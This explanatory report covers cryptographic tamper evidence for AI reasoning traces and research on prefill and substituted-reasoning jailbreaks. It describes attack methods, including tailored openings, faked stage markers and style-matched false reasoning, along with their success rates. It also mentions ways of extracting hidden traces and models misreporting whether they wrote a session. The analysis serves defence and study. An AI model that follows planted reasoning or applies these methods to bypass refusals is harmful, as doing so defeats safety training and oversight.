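# Tamper evidence for the reasoning traces of AI models

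## How reasoning traces travel, and how changes to them can be detected

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. In the trace, the model may restate the question, try an approach, abandon it and try another, and it draws on all of this when it writes the visible answer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to these models through an API, an interface that receives requests from a customer's program, called the client. The company often sends the trace to the client, which sends it back with the next request.

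That arrangement gives the model's reasoning to people who might want to change it. They can edit or invent a trace and pass it off as the model's own (substituted reasoning). They can also supply the opening words of the model's answer (a prefill), which the model then continues. Several providers therefore return the trace as a protected block, which usually hides the text and provides tamper evidence, meaning that the provider can detect any alteration when it checks the record. It is less clear how far this defends a model, because an attacker can also steer reasoning that the model produces itself (hijacked thinking) without altering any record.

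### Why text in the context passes for the model's own

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation, a process called autoregression. The sequence so far, called the context, contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the trace and any earlier answers, in a fixed layout that marks who each part came from.

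The model's only memory of a conversation is the text it receives with each request. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, call the continuing conversation an "illusion" that the client maintains by resubmitting all the earlier messages each time. Nothing inside the model records which tokens it generated, so a sentence placed where the layout puts the model's words affects the next calculation exactly as it would if the model had written it.

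A multiple-choice question in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, shows this on a small scale. The question asks for the Latin word for ant. After it the developer has written the start of a reply, "The answer is (", in the model's place. Claude Opus 4.5 returned a single letter, C. It had finished a sentence that it never began. (Anthropic's API now refuses such requests for newer models.)

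Brůna and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model treating everything earlier in its context as authoritative. They argue that only retraining could remove it, so the software around the model has to keep attackers out of the context. Models differ a good deal in how readily they follow planted text, and the same paper cites work in which recent Claude models showed some, though inconsistent, ability to notice that somebody had altered the history. A model that notices is only inferring from style or content that it didn't write the words, because it has no record to check them against.

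### One conversation through a stateless API

A stateless API does not store the conversation between requests, so the client resends the whole history each time. Anthropic's API works this way by default. A beta feature, message threads, lets the server store the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

A provider that wants to keep a model's reasoning hidden may still send the client an encrypted copy, so that the next request can pick up the reasoning without the provider having stored anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the server has the trace while it is producing a response but may not have it afterwards. Some customers use a zero-retention mode, some manage the conversation themselves, and in many applications the model stops repeatedly to wait for a tool.

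Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* follows a short exchange about the weather in Paris. The first request contains the user's question and a description of a tool that looks up the weather for a given city. Whoever controls the client can write anything in this request, but it would be strange to call that tampering, because no earlier version exists to compare it with.

The response contains a thinking block (Anthropic's name for its protected block) and a tool call, which consists of the tool's name, the input "Paris" and an identifier. The thinking block has a readable field, with a sentence or two about the user wanting the weather, and a "signature" field, with a long string of random-looking characters that contains the full trace in encrypted form. The readable sentences are a reasoning summary, written by a different model according to Anthropic's *Thinking*,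 the main guide to the feature. On newer models the readable field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. The client stores the whole response, and from then on the stored copy could differ from the original.

Next the client runs the tool. Anthropic's sample code uses a made-up temperature of 88°F, with a comment labelling it as a pretend response from a weather service. The provider could not tell it from a real one. A tool result comes from outside the provider, and either the client or whoever runs the weather service can set it to anything.

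In the second request, the client repeats the tool description and the question, then includes the model's two-part output exactly as received, then adds the tool result with the matching identifier. The client could change any of the earlier pieces at this point. It could reword the question, swap Paris for London in the tool call, leave out the thinking block, or alter characters in the signature field. The server decrypts the signature field and puts the original trace back into the context, and the model continues to its answer of 88°F, or 31°C.

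The server rejects the request if someone has altered the signature field. Whether it detects the other changes depends on the provider and the model. Anthropic's newest models, for instance, have a prefix check, which tests whether everything before a protected block is the same as when the model produced the block. If the user asked a follow-up question, the client would send the whole history a third time, including the final answer, which it could also edit. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude.

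Real sessions are much longer than this one. Many models now reason again after each tool result, so a single turn can produce several blocks. In Anthropic's example with two tools, a calculator and a sales database, the model produces three blocks instead of the one it would produce without reasoning between tool calls. For *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face. The sessions contained 315,320 reasoning blocks, an average of about 47 each. Some providers do not seal the trace at all. Brůna and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's API takes reasoning back in an ordinary text field that the client can edit.

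### Who can reach the transcript

The developer who writes the client can change the most. Developers can edit, reorder, delete or invent any plain text in the request, and they can remove a protected block or replace it with a different one, but they cannot read or rewrite what is inside a block. The attacker whom Brůna and colleagues assume has no special access, just an API account and knowledge of the message format, which any customer has. Most developers who alter a history do so for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or giving the model a sample answer to imitate.

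An end user of the developer's application normally controls only the text of their own messages. They can use that text to influence what the model reasons about, and so attempt hijacked thinking, but this leaves the record of the reasoning intact. The user can do more if the application assembles requests carelessly. Green warns developers of chat applications that a malicious user might insert data that the API then reads as a reasoning block, and tells them to sanitise user input. The author of a web page or email that a tool fetches is in a similar position to the end user, because their text enters the transcript as a tool result.

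Publishers of shared sessions are a less familiar party. People post the full record of an agent's work so that others can check it or continue it, and Panfilov and colleagues point out that long research runs are expensive, which makes it attractive to resume someone else's. Before posting, the publisher can change the file in any way a developer can change a request, but the person who resumes the session bears the consequences. That person sends the history from their own account, perhaps with their own files within the model's reach, and cannot read the protected blocks.

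Intermediary services sit between client and provider and let a developer use many companies' models through one interface. In *How Vercel AI Gateway handles Claude thinking blocks and signatures*, a post on the forum of the hosting company Vercel, Nekomiya Hinata (2026) reported that Vercel's gateway accepts reasoning in one field and converts it to the format that DeepSeek expects, and asked how the gateway treats Claude's signatures. A service that converts formats has to read the messages, and the usual encryption of web traffic does not prevent this, because the gateway is itself one end of the connection. The gateway can change requests to the provider, as a developer can, but it can also change responses before the developer sees them. The provider's check can't catch a changed response on its way to the developer, because the provider checks a block only when it is sent back.

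### The cryptographic tools

Could the developer do the checking instead? That depends on the kind of cryptography in the block.

The simplest tool for detecting a change is a hash function. It turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can practically work back from the value to the data. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a procedure in which one computes a hash H1 of the data, keeps it, and later computes H2 from the data that has come back. If H1 = H2, one can assume that nothing has changed. However, a hash involves no secret, so a client that holds both a trace and its hash can edit the trace and compute a new hash to match.

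A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key. IEEE's *Message authentication* describes how the sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. With reasoning traces, the same company is both sender and receiver. It sends the trace and tag to the client, which returns them a few seconds or a few days later without ever having the key.

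In a toy version of the check, a shopping agent's trace contains the words "ask before paying". The provider turns each word into a number by adding up its letters, with a = 1, b = 2 and so on, which gives 31, 51 and 72. It then uses a secret key k, here 7, to compute 31k + 51k² + 72k³. The remainder after division by 101 is the tag, which is 41. If somebody changes "before" to "after", whose letters add up to 50, the provider recomputes the tag from the altered words, gets 93 instead of 41, and rejects the message.

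A forger who does not know the key and picks a tag at random has one chance in 101 of fooling this toy scheme. (Anyone who sees one message with its tag can also narrow the key down to at most three candidates.) A 128-bit tag has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a single guess succeeds with probability about 3 × 10^−39. Someone who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have roughly one chance in ten trillion of succeeding.

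Real algorithms fall a little short of that ideal. GCM, a widely used method, computes its tag from a sum of the same general shape as the toy's, and a forger's odds of success grow roughly in proportion to the message's length. IETF's *GCM-SST* (2025), a draft internet standard, credits this weakness to the cryptographer Ferguson. For a 64-kilobyte trace, which GCM processes as 4,096 pieces, the odds are about one in 2^116, still far too low for anyone to misuse a protected block by guessing tags.

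A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anybody can verify the result with the matching public key. If a provider signed its traces this way, a developer behind a gateway or a stranger reading a posted session could check the blocks independently. Anthropic's field is called "signature", but Green tested it and concluded that it appears to contain no actual signature. He found what looks like encrypted text with an authentication check, and the API rejected it when he changed any of its opaque parts or swapped one in from another block. Only someone with the provider's secret key can run that kind of check, so developers have to trust the traces they receive.

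Authenticated encryption with associated data fits this description. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008), an internet standard, defines it by two operations. Encryption produces a ciphertext C from a secret key K, a plaintext P (here the trace), associated data A, and a nonce N, a value that should be different each time the same key encrypts something. Decryption takes K, N, A and C and returns either the original plaintext or the symbol FAIL.

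Associated data travels unencrypted, but changing it also produces FAIL. McGrew's examples are network addresses and protocol version numbers. For a reasoning trace, the associated data could be an account number or the name of a model. The standard deliberately leaves detecting replay to the application, so an unaltered block sent back in the wrong place will still decrypt unless the associated data or another check ties it to the right place.

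Panfilov and colleagues describe providers' blocks as envelopes containing a nonce, a tag, the ciphertext and a header that can specify the model, block type, version and key. They are describing the blocks from outside the providers, and they write that, as of July 2026, no provider had described its mechanism in detail.

### Integrity, origin, secrecy and faithfulness

Checking that a block is valid does not establish that its reasoning is sound. Cryptographers distinguish between the properties a check can establish. NIST's *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020) lists confidentiality, data integrity and source authentication as separate services. Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* defines confidentiality and integrity separately, even though these algorithms provide both at once. A reasoning trace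 also needs to be faithful, a property outside the scope of cryptography.

Integrity means that the text is unchanged, and it does not require secrecy. A provider could send the trace in plain text with a tag, and an edit would still fail the check. Encrypting the trace does not guarantee integrity, because some common forms of encryption, when used without a tag, let a person flip chosen bits of the hidden text without being able to read it. A valid tag on one block also does not show whether another block is missing or whether someone has rewritten the visible messages around it.

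Origin means who wrote the text. Anthropic uses the signature field to verify that Claude generated a block. However, a valid tag proves only that somebody with the key sealed the block, and the key belongs to the provider's servers, not to any one model. Green inferred from his experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic were each probably using a single key for every customer. Under that design, a valid tag alone shows only that the provider's system sealed the text for some customer at some time. To establish that a particular model wrote it in a particular conversation, the envelope has to carry more information, which the server has to compare with the request. Even then, proof of origin doesn't show what prompted the text. If a hostile web page steers a model, the model still writes its own trace, and the server seals it like any other.

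Secrecy concerns who can read the trace. Providers want it largely to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. It also prevents paying customers, outside researchers and anyone who resumes a poisoned session from reading the trace. Secrecy has proved easier to bypass than integrity. The length of a block shows roughly how much the model reasoned, and Green used that signal to recover a secret the model had been told not to reveal. Panfilov and colleagues got weaker models to write out the hidden traces of stronger ones from the same provider without having to forge any tags.

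A trace is faithful if it is a true account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model settles on an answer because a hint in the prompt pointed to it, then writes out a calculation that reaches the same answer. The server encrypts the calculation, computes a tag for it, and accepts it back with the next request. The calculation is misleading even though the model wrote it, the text is unchanged, and nobody outside can read it. Checking the tag does not detect this, because the tag depends on the text, the key and the associated data, none of which holds any information about the computation inside the model that led to the answer. Someone who sees only the reasoning summary is even less able to judge faithfulness, because a second model wrote the summary and no outsider can compare it with the trace.

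## Prefilled answers and substituted reasoning: what they do to a model

Tamper evidence is worth having only if altered text does harm. Researchers have tried planting text at the start of the model's answer (a prefill) and in the reasoning before it (substituted reasoning). They mostly measure the harm by giving the model dangerous requests and counting how often it complies, because refusals are easy to count. The results vary widely with the model and where the text goes.

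### Why a supplied opening makes refusal less likely

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill in terms of next-token probabilities. A model M normally chooses every token of its answer to a request x, starting with one sampled from P_M(· | x). In a prefill attack, somebody else fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k, and the model's own choices begin with the next one, y_{k+1}:

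y_{k+1} ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The dot stands for every possible next token, and ~ means the model samples from the distribution on the right. The attacker has not changed the request or the model.

Safety training often teaches a model to give words of refusal a high probability immediately after a harmful request. A prefilled opening skips the point where the model would start with those words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a refusal 99 times in 100, and that once it has started to comply, it switches to refusing only 10 times in 100. Without a prefill, it gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.9). If someone supplies a compliant opening, the rate rises to 90%, because the model can't start with a refusal.

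Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, found a similar pattern inside open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They translated the models' internal activity into words and tracked two groups of words, one related to refusal and one to harm, at each token of a planted opening. Both signals weakened as the opening went on, but by its end only the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful while complying with it. Longer openings also succeeded more often. Short ones worked on 54% to 89% of requests, depending on the model and the test set, and 500-token openings worked on 83% to 94%.

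### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefills so far, on 50 open-weight models from six developers. Their main set of 179 requests focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared five versions of 23 kinds of opening, for a total of 115 attempts. As a control, they sent the model the same request 115 times without a prefill. Two other models graded the answers without seeing the prefills. An attempt succeeded only if both graders judged the answer harmful and one of them rated its helpfulness at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

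For nearly all of the recent large models the researchers highlight, at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded on close to 100% of requests. For the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the figure was 75%. In the control, which repeated the requests without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of them. Most of the other models refused far more consistently until the researchers added a prefill. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

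Averaged over six models, prefilled openings that only agreed to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, those that also named the topic succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective kind succeeded on 73.7%. A low success rate for a single stock opening is therefore a poor guide to how a model would fare against a persistent attacker.

Tamper evidence could not have prevented any of this. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own machine controls the whole context, with no provider to check it. They can also edit the model's weights to remove its refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models that other people had edited this way, and these gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests. For hosted models, the study is useful mainly as a measure of what happens when nothing outside the model blocks planted text.

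It probably overstates the risk for a hosted model that hides its reasoning. In most of the reasoning models, the researchers planted the text at the start of the reasoning. The harmful material then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal. The researchers still counted these cases as successes because the material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. A customer who receives only an encrypted trace and a refusal would find it harder to get the material.

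OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B behaved differently. When the researchers planted their general-purpose openings in its reasoning, only 25% of requests yielded a harmful answer, even counting all 115 attempts. When they left the reasoning empty and planted the openings in the answer, the figure was at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every kind of opening. When the researchers instead planted false reasoning in the style of GPT-OSS's own safety checks, they succeeded on 92.2% of requests, and the mathematics score fell by only 4.8 points.

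### Six conditions on three hosted models

Brůna and colleagues separated the effect of false reasoning from that of a prefill in models available through an API. They tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, under six conditions, for 1,800 planned cases. The answer had no supplied opening, the same opening for every prompt, or an opening tailored to the prompt, each with and without false reasoning. An uncensored model wrote different false reasoning for each prompt, and the researchers ended it with the same sentence every time to discourage the target model from reasoning further.

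DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models under test, also graded the answers. It received only the newly generated text and scored it as a hit, a partial hit (more than a sentence of harmful material before the model broke off) or a miss. One researcher regraded 100 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic grade on 92. The table gives the percentage of hits, with partial hits in brackets. Gemini returned 99 usable answers for the fixed opening alone and 97 for the fixed opening with false reasoning. Every other cell is based on 100 answers.

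| What the attacker supplied | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Fixed opening | 78 (1) | 19 (22) | 1 (2) |
| Tailored opening | 83 (0) | 56 (2) | 1 (1) |
| False reasoning only | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| False reasoning and fixed opening | 99 (0) | 65 (3) | 1 (8) |
| False reasoning and tailored opening | 97 (0) | 76 (1) | 0 (5) |

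False reasoning by itself produced one harmful answer in 300 attempts, the same as the bare request. No harmful answers in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When combined with the fixed opening, the same reasoning raised the opening's success rate by 46 percentage points on DeepSeek and 21 on Gemini.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results hardly changed. Its partial hits rose from 2 to 8 when the researchers added false reasoning to the fixed opening, but with 100 prompts in each condition, that rise could be chance.

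DeepSeek resisted prefilled openings better than Gemini did, and Brůna and colleagues suggest that reasoning sometimes lets DeepSeek recover partway through an answer. Its 22 partial hits with the fixed opening fit that idea. But other differences between the models could also explain the results. They come from different companies with different safety training, and Gemini's API leaves its safety filters off by default.

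### What protecting the reasoning field could have stopped

For DeepSeek, Brůna and colleagues put the false reasoning in the API's editable reasoning field. If DeepSeek had rejected every altered reasoning field and changed nothing else, an attacker could still have prefilled the opening of the answer. The attack's success rate would have fallen from 65% to 19% with the fixed opening, and from 76% to 56% with the tailored one.

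Over the four conditions that include an opening, DeepSeek gave 216 harmful answers in 400 attempts. Two of those conditions also add false reasoning. If we replace their results with those for the same openings alone, the total falls to 150. Protecting the reasoning field would therefore have prevented 66 harmful answers, a little under a third. An attacker using the best remaining method would still have succeeded on 56% of prompts.

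Checking for tampered reasoning blocks would not have lowered the figures for Gemini and Claude, including Gemini's 99%. Neither API offered an editable reasoning field, so the researchers put the false reasoning in ordinary answer text, formatted to look like a reasoning block. A provider checking its protected blocks would find nothing wrong, because none had been altered. Even the estimated reduction for DeepSeek assumes that false reasoning would fail in that model's answer text, which the experiment did not test.

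Refusing prefills would have achieved far more than closing the reasoning field to editing. Without prefilled openings, the highest rate left in the table is 1%, even if DeepSeek's reasoning field stays editable. Some providers already refuse prefills. On these figures, a provider that could adopt only one of the two measures should refuse prefills.

### Why other studies found false reasoning effective

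That advice depends on false reasoning being harmless by itself, and Brůna and colleagues have only a tentative explanation for why it was. Their false reasoning ended with a complete sentence, which many different words can follow, including those that begin a refusal. An opening that breaks off mid-sentence has few natural continuations, and most of them are compliant. Brůna and colleagues did not measure how probable these continuations were. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers some indirect support. In models that reasoned without interference, the choice between refusing and complying was already strongly encoded in the model at the beginning of the trace, and later reasoning often had little influence on it.

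Other researchers have changed models' behaviour with false reasoning and no prefilled answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model in a family of five and made the other four continue from them. The models became closer in safety to whichever model had written the reasoning. On 313 harmful prompts, the four models' average rate of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%, and the largest model's rate fell from 72% to 35%. Reasoning from the safest model raised the weakest model's rate from 14% to 51%. Qwen3-4B, a model from a different line, dropped from 95% to 77% with the unsafe reasoning, and to 84% with reasoning from the safest of the five, which was itself less safe than Qwen3-4B.

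Peng and colleagues tested small open-weight models, most of which answered many of the prompts unsafely even without interference, whereas the three models that Brůna and colleagues tested had refused almost everything. Peng and colleagues also put the text in the real reasoning section and cut it off after 200 words, so the model continued an unfinished line of thought. Both differences make a large effect more likely.

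Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, put the false reasoning in the user's message. In their main experiments on the two GPT-OSS models, the text imitated the markers that separate one stage of a response from the next, so that the model behaved as if it had already finished reasoning. One version contained a brief false finding that the request was acceptable, and another contained a detailed plan written for the attacker's purpose. They call the second version "reasoning hijack", but by the definitions used here it is substituted reasoning, because the model did not produce it. Through a commercial API, the plan's success rate across five test sets was 88% to 92% with the smaller model and 94% to 97% with the larger. This rate averages several measures, one of which counts any answer scoring above 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, a much lower threshold than the 0.8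 that Struppek and colleagues used.

The effect varied by model here too. The brief false finding had almost no effect on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with average harm scores between 0 and 4 out of 100, but the detailed plan raised them to between 28 and 74. A later revision of the paper adds GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't use those models' stage markers, so the researchers tested only the plan and a rewording attack that needs no markers. Harm scores ranged from 14 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 42 for GPT-5.4-nano.

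Chen and colleagues also examined the internals of the smaller GPT-OSS model. When they fed its own reasoning on harmless prompts back to it as user input, its next-token probabilities at the start of the answer were identical to those in normal operation. In another test, they copied the internal activity from the reasoning stage of a run that had ended in refusal into a run that had ended in compliance. The outcome flipped for all 50 prompts. Planted reasoning also shifted the model's conclusion on 80% of a set of factual questions, so the effect extends beyond safety. At least for this model, the agreement between the answer and the planted text is unlikely to be a coincidence.

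The ending only partly accounts for the disagreement between the studies. The false reasoning in *Strong but Brittle* also came to a proper end, and it worked. A clean ending strengthened the attack when Struppek and colleagues planted tailored reasoning in Qwen3-Next Thinking. The attack succeeded on 54.8% of requests if the model could go on reasoning afterwards and on 83.8% if they ended the reasoning stage straight after the planted text. What the false reasoning says, and how closely it resembles the model's own, seems to matter at least as much. The attack's success rate on GPT-OSS 120B rose from 25% to 92.2% on the same requests when only the style of the planted reasoning changed.

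It is therefore safest to assume that the near-zero result from Brůna and colleagues applies only to the one style of false reasoning and the three models they tested. Against better-written text, or on a model that relies heavily on its reasoning to decide whether to refuse, protecting the reasoning field could prevent much more than the table shows. It would not have stopped the attacks in *Strong but Brittle*, however, because those were in the user's message, which is meant to contain whatever the user writes. Chen and colleagues removed the stage markers from incoming messages. This nearly eliminated the simplest attack in its original form, but a version rewritten without markers still succeeded on 38% to 50% of prompts, and the detailed plan succeeded on 85%.

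### Training a model to recover

A provider can also try to make the model less likely to follow planted text. This defence applies wherever the text appears, including places that no tag covers.

General safety training helps somewhat against prefilled answers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method aimed at attacks in the user's prompt. Across five models, the method also cut the average success rate of prefills of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded in 83.5% to 87.5% of attempts on Llama3-8B.

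Training on prefills directly has done better. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to respond after a planted opening as they would respond to the bare request. They measured the extra compliance that an opening causes:

PAR = P(comply | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k) − P(comply | x)

The prefill attack rate (PAR) was 0.0% in 50 attacks on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. The researchers built their openings from the 23 kinds that Struppek and colleagues had catalogued, so the result does not show how the models would handle an unfamiliar kind.

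Three other versions of the training, which compare the model's internal activity with and without the attack on the text that both inputs share, had no effect against prefills. This is probably because a language model's activity at each token doesn't depend on later tokens. The request comes before the prefilled opening, so the activity over the request is the same with or without the prefill, and the training has no difference to correct.

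To train models to recover from false reasoning, Peng and colleagues started some training exercises partway through unsafe reasoning written by another model, and rewarded the final answer. The model earned a high reward only if it abandoned that reasoning. Harmless questions started from overcautious reasoning, so a model that refused everything would also earn a low reward. They trained two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful. When they planted harmful reasoning after training, safety scores were 24% higher than with the other training methods they compared. The models also gave safer answers to ordinary jailbreak prompts with no planted text, and they kept their ability in mathematics.

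Yang and colleagues intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. Their system measures the refusal and harm signals at the start of the model's turn, before any planted text, and then raises the refusal signal again whenever it drops. On three models, this kept the success rate of short openings to 3.8% or less and that of 500-token openings to 2.5% or less. On a fourth, Qwen3-8B, long openings still succeeded on 11.5% of prompts in one test set. The method also causes some unnecessary refusals for ordinary users. Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding questions, for instance, rose from 11.7% to 17% in one test. The researchers switched reasoning off in both Qwen models, so the results for these two cover only planted answers.

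Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence that a commercial model can resist both prefilled answers and substituted reasoning. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic says it evaluates susceptibility to prefills, and they take the model's resistance as a sign that the weakness can be fixed. They could not determine which part of its training was responsible.

### Whether a model can tell that the words are not its own

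*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or edited, an ability it calls prefill awareness. It measures detection, meaning that the model correctly says when asked that text was inserted or edited, separately from resistance, meaning that the model returns to the answer it would normally give. The distinction matters because a model might resist planted text without noticing it, just because the content is harmful.

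To avoid harmful content, the researchers used 1,527 trivial choices and kept only those on which a model answered consistently across seven rewordings. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, prefers indie games to blockbusters. The researchers planted text in the model's turn that argued for blockbusters, let the model continue, and then asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier words. Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the planted passages that contradicted its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never reported an insertion in untouched text.

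Counting planted and untouched passages equally, that is an accuracy of 55% to 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A more forceful way of asking raised detection of planted reasoning to 95%. Warning models in advance that someone might have planted text also raised detection, but it produced more false alarms. (For Claude, the "planted reasoning" was again an imitation in the visible answer.)

Whether a model detected planted text had little to do with whether it resisted it. When the opening of its answer was planted, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but went along with it anyway in 28% of cases. When its reasoning was planted, in 25% of cases it returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign. Differences in style mostly affected detection, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Planted text that reads like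 the model's own would therefore be harder to detect, and Wang and colleagues found that detection fell when the text imitated the model's earlier responses.

Models also rarely mention tampering unless asked. In a further test on 14 models, the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in an existing conversation and simply asked the model to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change, and they seldom did.

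Open-weight reasoning models are even worse at detecting edits to their real reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces from four such models and warned each model that its trace might have been altered. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and without the warning it was no better than guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were statistically indistinguishable from chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace, a change that a provider's tag check would always catch in a protected block.

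The four models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they notice oddities in general rather than recognise their own work. When they were told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They almost never located a step that someone had deleted or reworded. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, whose APIs do not let outsiders edit the reasoning. Those models may well be better at spotting changes.

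Stronger models also struggle to recognize their own output in realistic work. Wang and colleagues showed models long records of coding sessions and asked whether they had written the assistant's part. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim sessions that had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags left behind by the testing software, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the sessions, including most of its own successful ones. A provider that relied on its answers to detect tampering would reject many genuine records.

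## What Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek check when reasoning comes back

Models are poor at noticing edits to their reasoning, so the provider's server has to check for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return reasoning in encrypted blocks, while DeepSeek returns it as ordinary text. All four companies have rejected some requests in which reasoning was missing, though at least one does so mainly to keep the model working well. They also differ on whether they accept prefilled answers, which a provider can refuse without any cryptography.

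### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Anthropic's thinking block contains a readable summary and, in its "signature" field, an encrypted trace. *Troubleshooting thinking*, Anthropic's guide to common errors, lists a separate error for changes to each. If a client alters the signature field, truncates it or sends it back empty, the API returns an invalid signature error. If the client edits the summary, the API returns an error that thinking blocks in the latest assistant message cannot be modified. On the newest models, a third error covers an intact block that follows a changed conversation. By default, each error stops the request before the model processes the altered version.

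The error for edited summaries is a little surprising because the model never reads the summary, though an edited summary could still mislead a person who reads the saved transcript. To detect the edit without storing the conversation, the server presumably needs a record of the original summary, such as a hash, inside the signature field. Anthropic does not describe how this part works.

Most developers who see this error have made a mistake in their code. Anthropic gives two common causes: the client rebuilds the assistant's message instead of sending it back unchanged, or it filters the message by type and drops a kind of block it doesn't recognise. Such a filter could easily drop the "redacted" blocks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned. *Thinking encryption*, part of AWS's documentation for Claude, explains that when Anthropic's safety systems flagged the model's reasoning, the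 API encrypted some or all of it and returned it in one of these blocks, with no readable text. AWS says Claude 4 models do not produce them, though Anthropic's error messages still mention them.

Developers can leave reasoning out more easily than they can alter it. According to AWS, they strictly need to return thinking blocks only when the model is using tools. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older manual mode, in which developers set a budget for reasoning, and adds that the final assistant turn must begin with a thinking block. The adaptive mode that replaced it lets Claude decide how much to reason and does not have this rule.

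On the newest models, if a request fails because the earlier conversation has changed, Anthropic suggests that the developer remove every thinking block from the history, leave everything else in place, and try again. Removing one block but keeping later ones doesn't work. A client can therefore delete all of Claude's reasoning, though it can't rewrite it, and Claude will continue from the visible messages alone.

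These checks now protect more reasoning than they used to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models discarded the reasoning from previous turns, so a forged block from an earlier turn would have had no effect even if the server had accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5 and all models from 4.6 on keep earlier reasoning in the context, so in a long session dozens of blocks can influence the next answer.

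### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

If developers allow OpenAI to store each response, the client sends back only an identifier, and OpenAI supplies the reasoning from its own records. The client can't alter the reasoning because it never receives a copy.

OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form when a developer turns storage off or belongs to an organisation whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. Each reasoning item, OpenAI's name for its protected block, then has an "encrypted_content" field. OpenAI's current developer guide describes this as the default. In June 2026, an earlier version of the guide, *Reasoning models*, still told developers to request the field every time. The client never receives the trace in readable form, and receives a summary only on request.

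When a model has called a tool, OpenAI tells developers to send the model's reasoning items back with the tool's result and to keep everything in the original order. OpenAI's June guide only "highly recommended" returning the reasoning items, and said the server would ignore any that were irrelevant.

Developers have nevertheless run into stricter rules. One post on OpenAI's forum, *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, mentions an error for a tool call that arrives without its reasoning item. Another, *Responses API error with "type reasoning provided without its required following item*, reports the opposite problem with o4-mini, where the client had returned a reasoning item without the output that originally followed it. The server evidently required the two to be returned together. The current guide mentions neither error, so it is unclear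 whether this rule still applies to newer models.

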